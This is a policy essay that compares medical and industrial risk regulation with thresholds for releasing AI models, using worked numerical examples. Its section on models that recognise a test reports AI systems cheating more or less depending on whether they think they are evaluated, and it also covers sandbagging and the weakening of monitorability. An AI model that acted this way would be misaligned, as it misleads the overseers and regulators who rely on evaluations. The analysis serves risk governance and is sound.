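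An AI developer can't pass a deployment bar by cutting its price. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people by 0.05 percentage points, which is five expected deaths a year. If the developer halves the subscription price, the model still causes five expected deaths a year, or more if the lower price attracts more criminals. The developer has to make the model safer or control who uses it. Koessler and colleagues describe a simple version of a risk threshold in which the company can choose any safety measures that bring the risk below the limit before it goes ahead.

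The effect of a discount is also much easier to check, because NICE can calculate the new ICER as soon as it knows the new price. If a developer adds a filter that should stop four out of five attackers, the expected deaths fall from five to one, but only until attackers find a way around it.

A developer could still use money to reduce harm, such as by paying to repair software that hospitals rely on. A regulator should count this only to the extent that it makes attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging. Compensation is a poorer substitute because it can't help someone who has died, though it might be enough for a tenant whom a biased program wrongly rejected.

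### The patients who lose care

A patient normally agrees to take a drug and hopes to benefit from it. Someone who dies because criminals used an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers never agreed to the risk and may never have used the model. We may still be able to learn from NICE about such cases, despite this difference.

But NICE also harms people who didn't agree to the risk, because some patients lose care when the NHS pays for an expensive drug. The York team estimated that 411 more of these patients would have died if the NHS had paid full price for the eye drug ranibizumab. If a public body may accept 411 deaths to treat an eye disease, why shouldn't a regulator accept five from an AI model that helps millions of people?

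This reply shows that it is sometimes acceptable to impose a risk on people without their consent, since otherwise we would have to close every road and power station. But it doesn't justify treating the victims of an attack the way NICE treats patients who lose care.

The NHS has a fixed budget, so some patients will go without care whatever NICE decides. If NICE had rejected ranibizumab outright, people with diabetic eye disease would have lost the chance to see better. A developer that holds back a model also deprives people of benefits, and a missed diagnosis can kill someone just as an attack can. The people who lose those benefits are the closest equivalent of NICE's displaced patients, and a regulator should count their losses when it considers blocking a model. The victims of an attack are in a different position, because releasing the model exposes them to a new danger.

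Someone who waits longer for an operation this year because the health service funded an expensive drug may need such a drug next year. Before people know which illnesses they will get, they might agree to a rule that produces as much health as possible from a fixed budget. The same argument could justify some AI risks. If a model prevented 1,000 deaths a year and caused ten in the same population, most people who didn't know which group they would be in would probably want it released.

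However, the argument works only if the benefits are real and reach the people who bear the risk. If the York estimate is right, many of NICE's recommendations fail this test because they displace more health than they provide. The patients who lose care as a result then have a fair complaint, and NICE's practice is a poor justification for imposing similar losses on others.

Who decides also matters. NICE's committees are independent, whereas an AI company that releases a model collects the revenue and decides how much risk other people will bear. Economists call risk imposed on outsiders an externality, and Koessler and colleagues see it as a major reason to set risk thresholds. The case of displaced patients shows that a public authority may sometimes accept harm to people who haven't agreed to it, but it doesn't follow that a private company has the same right.

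### Risks that patients take for themselves

Medicines regulators already accept greater risks when patients' need is severe. Under the US rules in *Drugs Intended to Treat Life-threatening and Severely-debilitating Illnesses* (1988), part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers how severe a disease is and whether patients have a satisfactory alternative. The rules reflect the view that doctors and patients are "generally willing to accept greater risks or side effects" when an illness is life-threatening.

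Suppose a cancer drug prevents 30 deaths among every 100 patients, but its side effects kill two. It saves 28 lives overall, so the FDA might well approve it. A migraine drug that killed two in every 100 patients would be unacceptable, however well it relieved their headaches. The FDA can treat the two drugs differently without caring less about cancer patients, because the people who might die from the cancer drug are the same people it might save.

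The FDA will tolerate more harm, but only to people who stand to benefit. That makes its approach a better precedent for AI than NICE's severity modifier, which relaxes a limit on cost rather than on harm.

Regulators can also approve a medicine before the evidence is complete. MHRA's *Conditional marketing authorisations, exceptional circumstances MAs, scientific advice* sets four conditions for this:

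- The medicine's benefits outweigh its risks on the evidence so far.
- The company is likely to be able to provide full clinical data later.
- The medicine meets a need that existing treatments don't.
- The benefit of having it now is greater than the risk of acting on incomplete data.

Conditional approval lasts for one year, and the company can apply to renew it each year. It becomes a full licence once the company has supplied the missing data, if the benefits still outweigh the risks. Conditional approval determines whether the company may sell the medicine at all, unlike NICE's managed access, which determines who pays while doctors collect evidence.

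The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs a similar scheme. In a review of its decisions, EMA counted 30 conditional approvals and 22 unsuccessful cases. In all 22, its experts thought the risks outweighed the benefits. EMA could therefore accept missing data when a medicine was urgently needed, but not a medicine that seemed likely to do more harm than good.

Some patients can't wait even for conditional approval. Compassionate use allows groups of patients to receive an unlicensed medicine if they have a life-threatening, long-lasting or seriously debilitating illness, no satisfactory licensed treatment and no way to join a clinical trial. The medicine must already be in trials or under review for a licence, but researchers may not yet fully understand its safety or the right dose, according to EMA's *Compassionate use*. In April 2020, EMA advised countries on how to use the antiviral remdesivir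 in this way. Britain's scheme, described in MHRA's *Early Access to Medicines Scheme*, relies on a scientific opinion from the regulator that lasts up to a year.

A regulator could treat some AI products similarly. It might allow people with an untreatable disease to use an experimental program that suggests treatments, even if the program makes too many mistakes for general use. The users would need to understand the risk, and accepting the terms of service with a click is not good evidence that they do. The FDA requires informed consent and ethical review even in trials of drugs for life-threatening illnesses.

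The argument for accepting incomplete evidence fails when the people at risk are not the ones who might benefit. The MHRA has a separate approval route for medicines when full data would be impossible or unethical to collect. AI researchers have a similar problem with biological weapons, because they can't ethically run a trial to find out whether a model helps terrorists kill people. But the MHRA can accept the gap in the evidence because the patients who might be harmed are also the ones who might benefit, and an AI developer can't make that argument about the victims of a pandemic.

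### Different limits for workers and the public

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has more experience with risks to people who don't choose them. Its report *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) gives the example of a dam that endangers people nearby while people further away share the benefits. HSE observed that people accept much less risk from other people's activities than from their own.

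Its limits reflect this difference:

| Who is at risk | Yearly risk of death | How HSE treats the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who goes solo rock climbing for five hours every weekend | About 1 in 100 | A personal choice, outside these limits |
| A worker | 1 in 1,000 | Normally the most it will tolerate |
| A member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Normally the most it will tolerate |
| A worker or a member of the public | 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable |

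HSE based the limit for workers on the risks they already accepted. Fishermen were almost the only large group of workers in Britain who faced a risk above one in 1,000, though some smaller groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, did too. Basing the limit on accepted risks has the same weakness as NICE's original threshold, because a risk isn't reasonable just because people have put up with it.

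The limit for the public is ten times stricter, at one in 10,000. HSE thought it "clear" that the difference should be at least this large, and noted that the public limit happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Michael Barnes, who led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, suggested one in 100,000 instead. HSE kept its general limit but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations, partly because it thought they could meet that standard.

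HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the approach to other industries. It explains that a pure comparison of costs and benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so it could justify almost any danger to the people nearby if an activity is valuable enough. HSE therefore limits the risk that anyone may be exposed to, and weighs costs against benefits only below that limit. It allows an activity above the limit only for exceptional reasons.

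An AI regulator would need a limit for outsiders similar to the one for the public, a ceiling on risk that no ordinary benefit can justify exceeding. NICE's thresholds don't work this way, because a large enough benefit or severity weight can justify a larger loss to other patients.

Applying HSE's numbers to AI would be a mistake, however, because a chemical plant mainly endangers people who live nearby, while a popular AI model could endanger everyone. If every person in Britain faced an annual risk of death of one in 10,000, almost 7,000 people would die each year. Even a risk of one in a million would mean almost 70 deaths. HSE recognises that small individual risks can add up to an unacceptable total, and it has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once.

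### As low as reasonably practicable

Few industries come near HSE's upper limits. In 1999–2000 a construction worker's risk of dying at work was about one in 21,000. HSE relies more on the rule that employers must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

The legal test comes from a 1949 case against the National Coal Board. A company must take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble required is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. *ALARP "at a glance"*, published by the regulator, HSE, gives two deliberately easy examples. A company needn't spend £1 million to prevent five people from bruising their knees, but it should spend £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150.

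The ALARP rule favours safety. A measure that costs £3 million and prevents harm worth £1 million would fail an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, but the company might still have to pay for it, because a ratio of three to one may not be grossly disproportionate. HSE sets no fixed ratio, but it expects companies to accept a greater disproportion when the risk is larger.

This bias is reasonable because the company creates the danger and should have to justify leaving any of it in place. A limit alone would also give the company no reason to reduce the risk further once it had met the limit. Cost still counts because requiring zero risk would stop almost every activity.

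Koessler and colleagues note that critics consider ALARP vague and say it causes excessive caution and holds back innovation. HSE reduces the vagueness by comparing most companies with established good practice. That is harder with a new technology, where a company may have to compare risks and costs from first principles. For AI, a regulator would need to publish examples of safeguards it considers worth their cost. Otherwise, developers could interpret "reasonably practicable" as loosely as they now interpret "sufficiently".

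The rule would still improve on current practice. Under ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), OpenAI would have to explain why it hadn't taken the next most useful precaution, however generous its spending on its new monitoring system sounds.

### Users and outsiders

These precedents suggest that regulators should separate AI harms by who bears them:

| Who bears the harm | Examples | What the regulator should require |
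|---|---|---|
| Informed users | An adult who checks a chatbot's travel advice; a patient who knowingly tries an experimental health program | Users gain more than they lose, and greater need can justify greater risk |
| Vulnerable users | A child; someone in a mental health crisis | The same vulnerable group gains more than it loses, with stricter limits and safeguards that don't rely on warnings |
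| Outsiders | A job applicant whom a program rejects; a patient in a hospital under cyberattack; the victim of an engineered pandemic | A ceiling on serious harm, with the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable |

Most people who suffer discrimination by AI did not choose that risk, because the employer or landlord chooses the program. If an AI system escapes human control, even its regular users did not choose the risk, because using a chatbot doesn't mean consenting to a possible catastrophe.

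The regulator has to sort harms rather than products, since one product can harm all three groups. A doctor who uses a transcription tool may know that it sometimes leaves out the word "not", but the patient who receives the wrong treatment as a result may not know the doctor used it. The tool should have to meet the standard for each group it affects, so a large benefit to doctors wouldn't excuse a serious danger to patients.

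Vulnerable users need separate treatment because their risk can be high even when the average is low. In the late 1990s gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in Britain, below HSE's "broadly acceptable" level. HSE still took firm action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because they put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE also uses different criteria for schools, hospitals and old people's homes near hazardous plants. An AI company should likewise have to report harm to children separately, even if its product is very safe for the average user.

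The case for a ceiling is strongest when outsiders could die, suffer serious injury or lose something they can't easily recover, such as a home. Some lesser harms don't need one. A model that helps people write annoying marketing emails affects millions of people who never agreed to receive them, but a regulator can weigh that annoyance against the model's benefits.

### Release in other countries

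When NICE rejects a drug, the NHS in England saves the money even if Germany pays for the same drug. An AI regulator that rejects a system has much less control over the result if another country allows it, especially for people who did not choose the risk.

If Britain alone blocked a chatbot that harmed children, it could keep the product out of British app stores and protect many British children, though some would find a way around the block. But if Britain alone blocked a model that helped people break into computer networks, a criminal abroad could still use it against a British hospital, while the hospital's security staff might be unable to use it legally to find the weaknesses first.

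A country acting alone could avoid making this worse by banning general sale of the model but letting vetted defenders use it. It could also spend more on fixing software and preparing for pandemics. But it can't cap the total risk to its own citizens unless the countries where developers work enforce a cap too.

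## Catastrophic harms and unreliable estimates

A regulator can enforce a ceiling on risk only if it can tell which AI models exceed that ceiling. NICE can usually tell whether a drug is within its threshold, because an ICER is based on clinical trials, prices and disease models, and analysts understand the errors in these fairly well. The errors can still be large, and one cancer drug's ICER tripled when it was recalculated with NHS data. But NICE can limit the harm from such errors by asking for a lower price or using managed access.

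No AI catastrophe has happened yet, and nobody can run a trial of one, so estimates of the risk rely on experts' judgement and on tests of what models do under artificial conditions. Two careful estimates can easily differ by a factor of ten.

### Estimating the damage from cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt so far is Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the nonprofit SaferAI. The team modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, and broke each one into four factors:

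Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminals each attack ten small firms a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success. The yearly damage is $10 million. If AI raises all four factors by 50%, the damage rises to about $51 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so an analyst who doubles each factor by mistake overestimates the damage sixteenfold.

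The team first used sources such as police data and security companies' reports to estimate the factors for a world without useful AI. It then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two hacking tests. Finally, it used a computer to repeatedly draw random values from the experts' ranges and produce a range for the total damage.

Nine security experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the questioning. Each expert gives a best guess and a range for every factor, using a method designed to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert per round, so the team used a language model that simulated five experts to cover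 all nine scenarios.

With the best AI available in October 2025, the estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most in phishing. It fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than those the team had used for the world without AI, which lowered the averages, so the method may explain part of the fall.

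In the ransomware scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times those of the simulated experts. The human estimates were also inconsistent, and one was a third of the starting value for a world without AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and published them so that other experts could find where they disagree.

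*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes recent evidence that simulated experts' estimates correlate highly with those of real experts. This is promising because few people understand both AI development and a particular danger. But two sets of estimates can correlate perfectly even when one is always ten times lower than the other. Such estimates would be good enough for ranking risks, but not for checking a model against a fixed limit.

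Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates. A developer that could choose its own estimators might cut its official risk estimate tenfold without making its model any safer, so the regulator should choose the estimators.

Even a good estimate may not settle whether to block a release. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* describes a small survey of experts about worms, which are malicious programs that spread by themselves. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a worm attack costing at least $10 billion in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI with the relevant ability was widely available. But they disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

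### Forecasting catastrophe

The risk of cyberattacks is easier to estimate because there is a long record of past criminal attacks. For rarer disasters, researchers mostly have to ask panels of experts for estimates.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. The experts saw each other's anonymous reasoning and could change their answers. They gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or similarly severe damage to something like democracy. The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks at 21%, or 12% with practical, cost-effective precautions.

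A survey from May and June 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about a much larger disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on the speed of AI progress:

| By the year | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
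| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The same panel gave at most a one-in-four chance that, by 2031, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The experts in the other study gave almost the same chance, 21%, to a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks alone, although their definition used a threshold of 1 million deaths with the same financial threshold. Their definition also included damage to institutions, which may partly explain why their estimate wasn't much lower. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

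The two studies also combine answers differently. Saeri's team reports means and the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If nine experts put a risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 5%. A regulator with a limit of 1% would approve the model if it used the median and reject it if it used the mean. The mean makes sense if the tenth expert may know something the others don't, but the median is better if that expert is unreliable. The regulator would have to decide which to use before seeing the answers.

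### Models that recognise a test

AI companies rely more on testing their models than on forecasts. A drug has the same chemical effect in a trial as in ordinary use, and researchers often hide who receives it so that patients' expectations don't distort the results. Hiding a test from an advanced AI model is much harder, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

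Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that models often say they think they are being tested and guess at the test's purpose. The models occasionally behave differently as a result.

In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. In 43% of the transcripts, investigators found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

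peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure the change for a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. In a task that offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, the model cheated 34% of the time. When the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated 7% of the time. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But a regulator who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the cheating almost fivefold.

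Tests can also make models look worse than they are. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted them substantially in the other. A regulator therefore can't correct for this by adding a fixed margin to every result.

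Tests of a model's abilities are more reliable when they find a dangerous ability than when they don't. A model that breaks into a well-protected network clearly has the ability to do so, but one that fails may either lack the ability or be holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Raman, Madkour and colleagues, recommends that evaluators check for sandbagging. The difference in reliability is a problem because a company needs reassuring results to justify a release.

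OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes supplementing standard tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting of a test, but it is getting harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports signs, from the institute's tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. For a catastrophic risk, the regulator also needs an answer before the public starts using the model.

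### Why the sum breaks down

NICE compares the QALYs a drug adds with the QALYs its cost displaces. We could try the same thing with an AI model that prevents 2,000 deaths a year through better diagnosis but slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity:

| Added yearly chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
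| 1 in 10,000 | 80,000 | 78,000 more deaths |
| 1 in 400,000 | 2,000 | None |
| 1 in 10 million | 80 | 1,920 fewer deaths |

Releasing the model would be appalling if the first estimate is right, but if the last is right, blocking it would lead to almost 2,000 more deaths a year. No existing test can distinguish between the two. Better evidence about the model's benefits wouldn't help much either, because the estimates of the chance of catastrophe differ a thousandfold, so in practice whoever chooses the probability decides whether the model passes.

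A cautious regulator could compare its limit with the top of the estimated range instead of the average. Raman and colleagues suggest this as one option, and would respond to an uncertain result by collecting more data. Collecting more data works well for an experiment on whether a model helps novices plan a laboratory procedure, because adding participants will narrow the range. But such an experiment can't measure how many terrorists there are. If the range for the catastrophe stays as wide as in the table, the rule would block the model no matter how safe it was.

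Catastrophes also differ from everyday harms in that the losses come all at once. Suppose ten million people each face a separate one-in-a-million chance per year of serious injury from a chatbot. We would expect about ten injuries a year and would rarely see more than 20. Now suppose there is instead a single one-in-a-million chance per year that all ten million people are injured together. The expected number is still ten a year, but hospitals could not treat ten million people at once.

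This is a particular problem for AI because millions of people may depend on copies of the same model, with the same flaw. It also makes separate estimates hard to combine. If the 18 risks in the Delphi study each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they all had the same cause, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues think the risks are probably correlated but didn't estimate the combined chance.

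Some losses are also permanent. NICE can reverse a bad recommendation, and an aviation authority can tighten its rules after a crash, but a government can't correct its limit by trial and error if the first error might kill a tenth of humanity.

### The case for weighing catastrophe anyway

Some economists and philosophers make a serious argument for weighing AI catastrophe against AI's benefits. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could eventually prevent many of those deaths, delaying it would also kill people, and a regulator who left out the deaths from delay would be ignoring most of what is at stake.

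The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. After 40 years, survivors would be about 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction by then would be one in three. If every doubling of income is worth the same to people, the gamble is worth taking in Jones's model. If extra income loses its value faster than that, the acceptable risk falls sharply, because even unlimited wealth can improve a life only to a limited extent. The acceptable risk rises again if AI also cures diseases, since extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way.

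Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence relies on the extra years of life that superintelligence could bring. In its simplest calculation, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy young adult, they could expect about 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise even with a 97% chance that everyone died, because 3% of 1,400 is 42, which is more than 40.

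That result depends on a guess about the benefit that is at least as uncertain as any guess about the risk. If AI added ten years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the same calculation would give a maximum acceptable risk of 20%. The calculation also counts only people already alive, so it leaves out everyone who would never be born.

These models also concern whether and when humanity should build a transformative technology, which is a much bigger question than whether to release one model now or wait for a safer version, as a regulator usually has to decide. Delaying the diagnostic model in the table by three months would mean about 500 deaths that it could have prevented. The delay would still be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of the catastrophe by more than one in 1.6 million. Someone could accept Bostrom's reasoning and still support many delays of this kind, and his paper often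 favours a short pause before full deployment.

Raman and colleagues take the opposite position, that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. They define risk by both likelihood and severity, so their position makes most sense as a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe, whatever the benefits. It can't mean that any possibility of catastrophe is intolerable, because nobody can rule one out for an advanced model. They do want regulators to weigh benefits against risks below the limit.

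### Limits for large accidents

Safety regulators have dealt with rare disasters for decades, and many require an accident to be less likely the more people it could kill. In its 2001 report on tolerable risk, HSE says that an industrial accident that could kill 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is above one in 5,000 a year. Safety analysts often extend this limit in proportion, so that an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer.

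The Netherlands has used a steeper curve as a guideline for sites with dangerous chemicals. For accidents that kill at least ten people, the formula is:

Highest yearly chance = 1 in 1,000 ÷ (number of deaths)²

| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended in proportion | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
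| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

In the British column, the number of deaths multiplied by the limit is always 0.01 a year, so a death counts the same in a large accident as in a small one. The Dutch formula gives extra weight to large accidents, so one accident that kills 1,000 people counts as a hundred times worse than 100 accidents that kill ten people each. The Dutch guideline is a direct precedent for extra strictness about large accidents, which NICE's severity modifier couldn't justify.

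Large disasters deserve extra weight for good reasons, since they can overwhelm hospitals and destroy whole communities. But a regulator that spends its money on preventing one huge accident may save fewer lives than if it had spent the money on preventing many small ones.

Neither curve extends easily to AI. For 800 million deaths, the British limit would be about one in 80 billion a year. The lowest forecast in the survey above, 0.08% by 2030, is roughly one in 5,600 a year, more than ten million times the limit. The limit applies to a single factory and the forecast to all AI, so we shouldn't take the comparison literally. But even if the forecast overstates the risk a thousandfold, AI would still exceed the limit. No company could show that its model met such a limit, either.

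Aviation regulators do enforce a limit that sounds almost as strict, the one dangerous failure per billion flight-hours that Koessler and colleagues cite. The figure comes from accident records. Planes once had about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and system faults caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new planes to do no worse, so they allowed one serious accident from system faults per ten million hours. They assumed that a plane has about 100 possible faults that could cause such an accident and divided the allowance equally among them.

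A single plane would take about 114,000 years to fly a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If three hydraulic systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is one in a billion. This holds only if the failures are independent. In 1989 an engine broke apart on a United Airlines flight, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems at once.

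An AI company might make the same mistake with its safeguards. If a filter, a monitoring program and an identity check each stop 99% of attackers and fail independently, one attacker in a million should get past all three. But if the same stolen account gets an attacker past all three, the figure could be one in 100. Aviation also had decades of accident records to start from, and its engineers can measure how often a hydraulic pump fails. AI companies have no such records and no comparable way to measure how often a new model will behave dangerously.

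### Harms without a common unit

All these limits are defined in terms of deaths. Many AI harms, such as discrimination, loss of privacy or damage to democracy, don't kill anyone. NICE can compare a migraine with a cancer in QALYs, but there is no agreed way to convert a rigged election into QALYs.

Raman and colleagues recommend graded severity scales instead. A scale for deaths might start with 0 to 10, then 11 to 100, and continue up to millions, with a separate scale for property damage. They discuss an existing framework in which the steps grow roughly by multiples, so it covers both small incidents and disasters. They don't propose a standard scale, and they warn that the choice of measure affects how much risk people will accept. A chatbot that made a million people slightly lonelier would register on a scale of quality of life but score zero on a scale of deaths.

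Separate scales postpone the problem of comparing harms but don't remove it, because a regulator that applies the same rule to the top level of every scale treats the harms at that level as equally bad. The Delphi study put a million deaths at the same level as $100 billion in losses, or $100,000 per death. The Forecasting Research Institute's smaller event paired 50 deaths with the same $100 billion, or $2 billion per death, which is 20,000 times as much. Neither team meant to set a price on life, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their levels might not be equivalent. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule, which they put at the same level as a million deaths, might belong closer to 100 million deaths.

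Rights raise a further difficulty because many people don't think they should be traded off against other benefits at all. Suppose a hiring program saves three million applicants ten minutes each, or 57 years in total, but rejects 200 qualified people because of their ethnicity. If both effects were measured in a common unit, enough saved time could always outweigh the 200 rejections. Under discrimination law, however, saving other applicants time doesn't normally excuse an employer.

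A regulator can set a limit for this kind of harm without converting it into anything else. It could require that equally qualified applicants from different groups have nearly the same chance of an interview, and test the program with matched applications. The test would be far more reliable than any forecast of a pandemic, because the regulator could repeat it thousands of times.

The limit may still need to differ from place to place. Raman and colleagues point out that a poor country might not recover from damage to infrastructure that a rich one could afford to repair. They also note that unequal treatment by an AI system can cause deeper resentment among groups with a history of mistreatment, and recommend involving affected communities in setting thresholds.

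## A tiered bar for AI, worked through with numbers

The nearest published design for a tiered bar is *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society organised by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It proposes sorting AI systems by expected harm and deciding in advance which safeguards each tier requires. It does not relax the bar for people in great need, whereas NICE's severity modifier relaxes the cost-effectiveness bar for people with severe conditions. A rule modelled on NICE has to add a similar allowance for need, but without letting need justify a catastrophe.

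### The Oxford memo and later designs

Caputo and colleagues define a tier by the chance of a given harm. In their example, an 85% chance of fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable, but a 95% chance might not. For serious harm, a 1% chance might be acceptable, but a 5% chance might not.

They would measure safeguards in the same terms. In their example, which uses arbitrary figures, a new way of making a model refuse dangerous requests costs $500,000 and cuts successful misuse by 10%. The developer could compare it with other safeguards and choose whichever combination brings the system into a lower tier. A regulator could instead require certain safeguards, such as protection against model theft, whatever they cost. If nobody can put numbers on a harm, they would define the tiers by scenarios or, failing that, by capabilities.

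The memo also recommends a safety buffer, so that measurement errors don't put a dangerous system in too low a tier. The buffer is larger for more serious tiers.

Caputo and colleagues want regulators to consider benefits too, but think nobody can measure them well enough yet. For example, it is hard to predict how much one model will help to cure cancer. They recommend concentrating on harm until the measurements improve. That approach is sensible for a general-purpose model, but a medical program can go through a trial, as a drug does, so a regulator could start counting benefits for medical programs.

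Later designs each develop part of this idea. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines all combine estimates of probability with some absolute requirements. An airliner, for example, must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. They sketch an arrangement for AI in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set beforehand. They argue that the probability of the very worst harms must be zero, but accept that nobody can currently verify an AI system that thoroughly. A rule for use today therefore needs to allow a small probability instead of zero.

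*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from rules that require banks to hold larger buffers against riskier assets. It scores a model by multiplying its training compute by its autonomy and its reach, which it measures against the most autonomous and most widely used systems in the industry. A model with a compute of 100, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40. If a rival then became twice as widely used as the previous leader, the first model's reach would fall to 0.25 and its score to 20. A fixed ceiling avoids lowering the score of a model that is just as dangerous as before.

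*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that existing frameworks specify what developers should do as capabilities rise but barely address who may obtain those capabilities. It proposes tiers of access, which matter for the general-purpose model below.

Companies have also published parts of such a rule. Meta's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), commits the company to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios and Meta can't reduce the danger. Below that level, Meta weighs risks against benefits. This tiered structure is right, but the "uniquely enable" test excludes a model that makes an attack ten times easier without being the only way to carry it out. The framework also gives no probability.

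Another framework does set numerical limits, which differ by harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty. These limits apply to test scores rather than to the risk of harm. A model that answers one restricted question in 25 would pass, but someone who asked it 50 such questions could expect two answers.

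### The three steps

The rule below takes its ceiling from safety regulation and its weights for need from NICE. A system has to pass all three steps before release:

1. **The ceiling.** The yearly chance that the system causes a catastrophe must not exceed a fixed limit. No benefit can offset a higher chance.
2. **The comparison.** The system's benefit, multiplied by a weight for the severity of its users' need, must exceed its expected harm, multiplied by a weight for harm to people who never agreed to the risk.
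3. **The running total.** The risk of catastrophe from all released systems together, including the new one, must stay within a total allowance.

Written as a formula, the comparison is:

Benefit × need weight > expected harm × harm weight

The developer first subtracts any harm to users from the benefit, as NICE does with a drug's side effects. The right side then includes only harm to other people. Limits on discrimination and on harm to children would apply separately, because neither belongs in a sum of QALYs. A developer that passes would still have to take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable.

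The figures in the following cases are invented, except for the need weights of 1, 1.2 and 1.7, which are NICE's. The ceiling for an event that kills a million people is one in a million a year. Each death is a loss of 30 QALYs. The harm weight is 1.5, and the total allowance is five in a million a year.

### A medical program and a shopping app

A program monitors people with advanced heart failure at home and calls an ambulance when they get worse. Each year its users gain 1,000 QALYs, while other people lose 700 because its false alarms delay their ambulances. The program has no realistic way of causing a catastrophe, so the decision to deploy it depends only on how the gains compare with the losses.

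With the harm weight, the 700 QALYs count as 1,050. The program's users have lost enough of their future health to qualify for a need weight of 1.2, which raises the benefit from 1,000 QALYs to 1,200, so the program passes. Without the need weight, it would fail.

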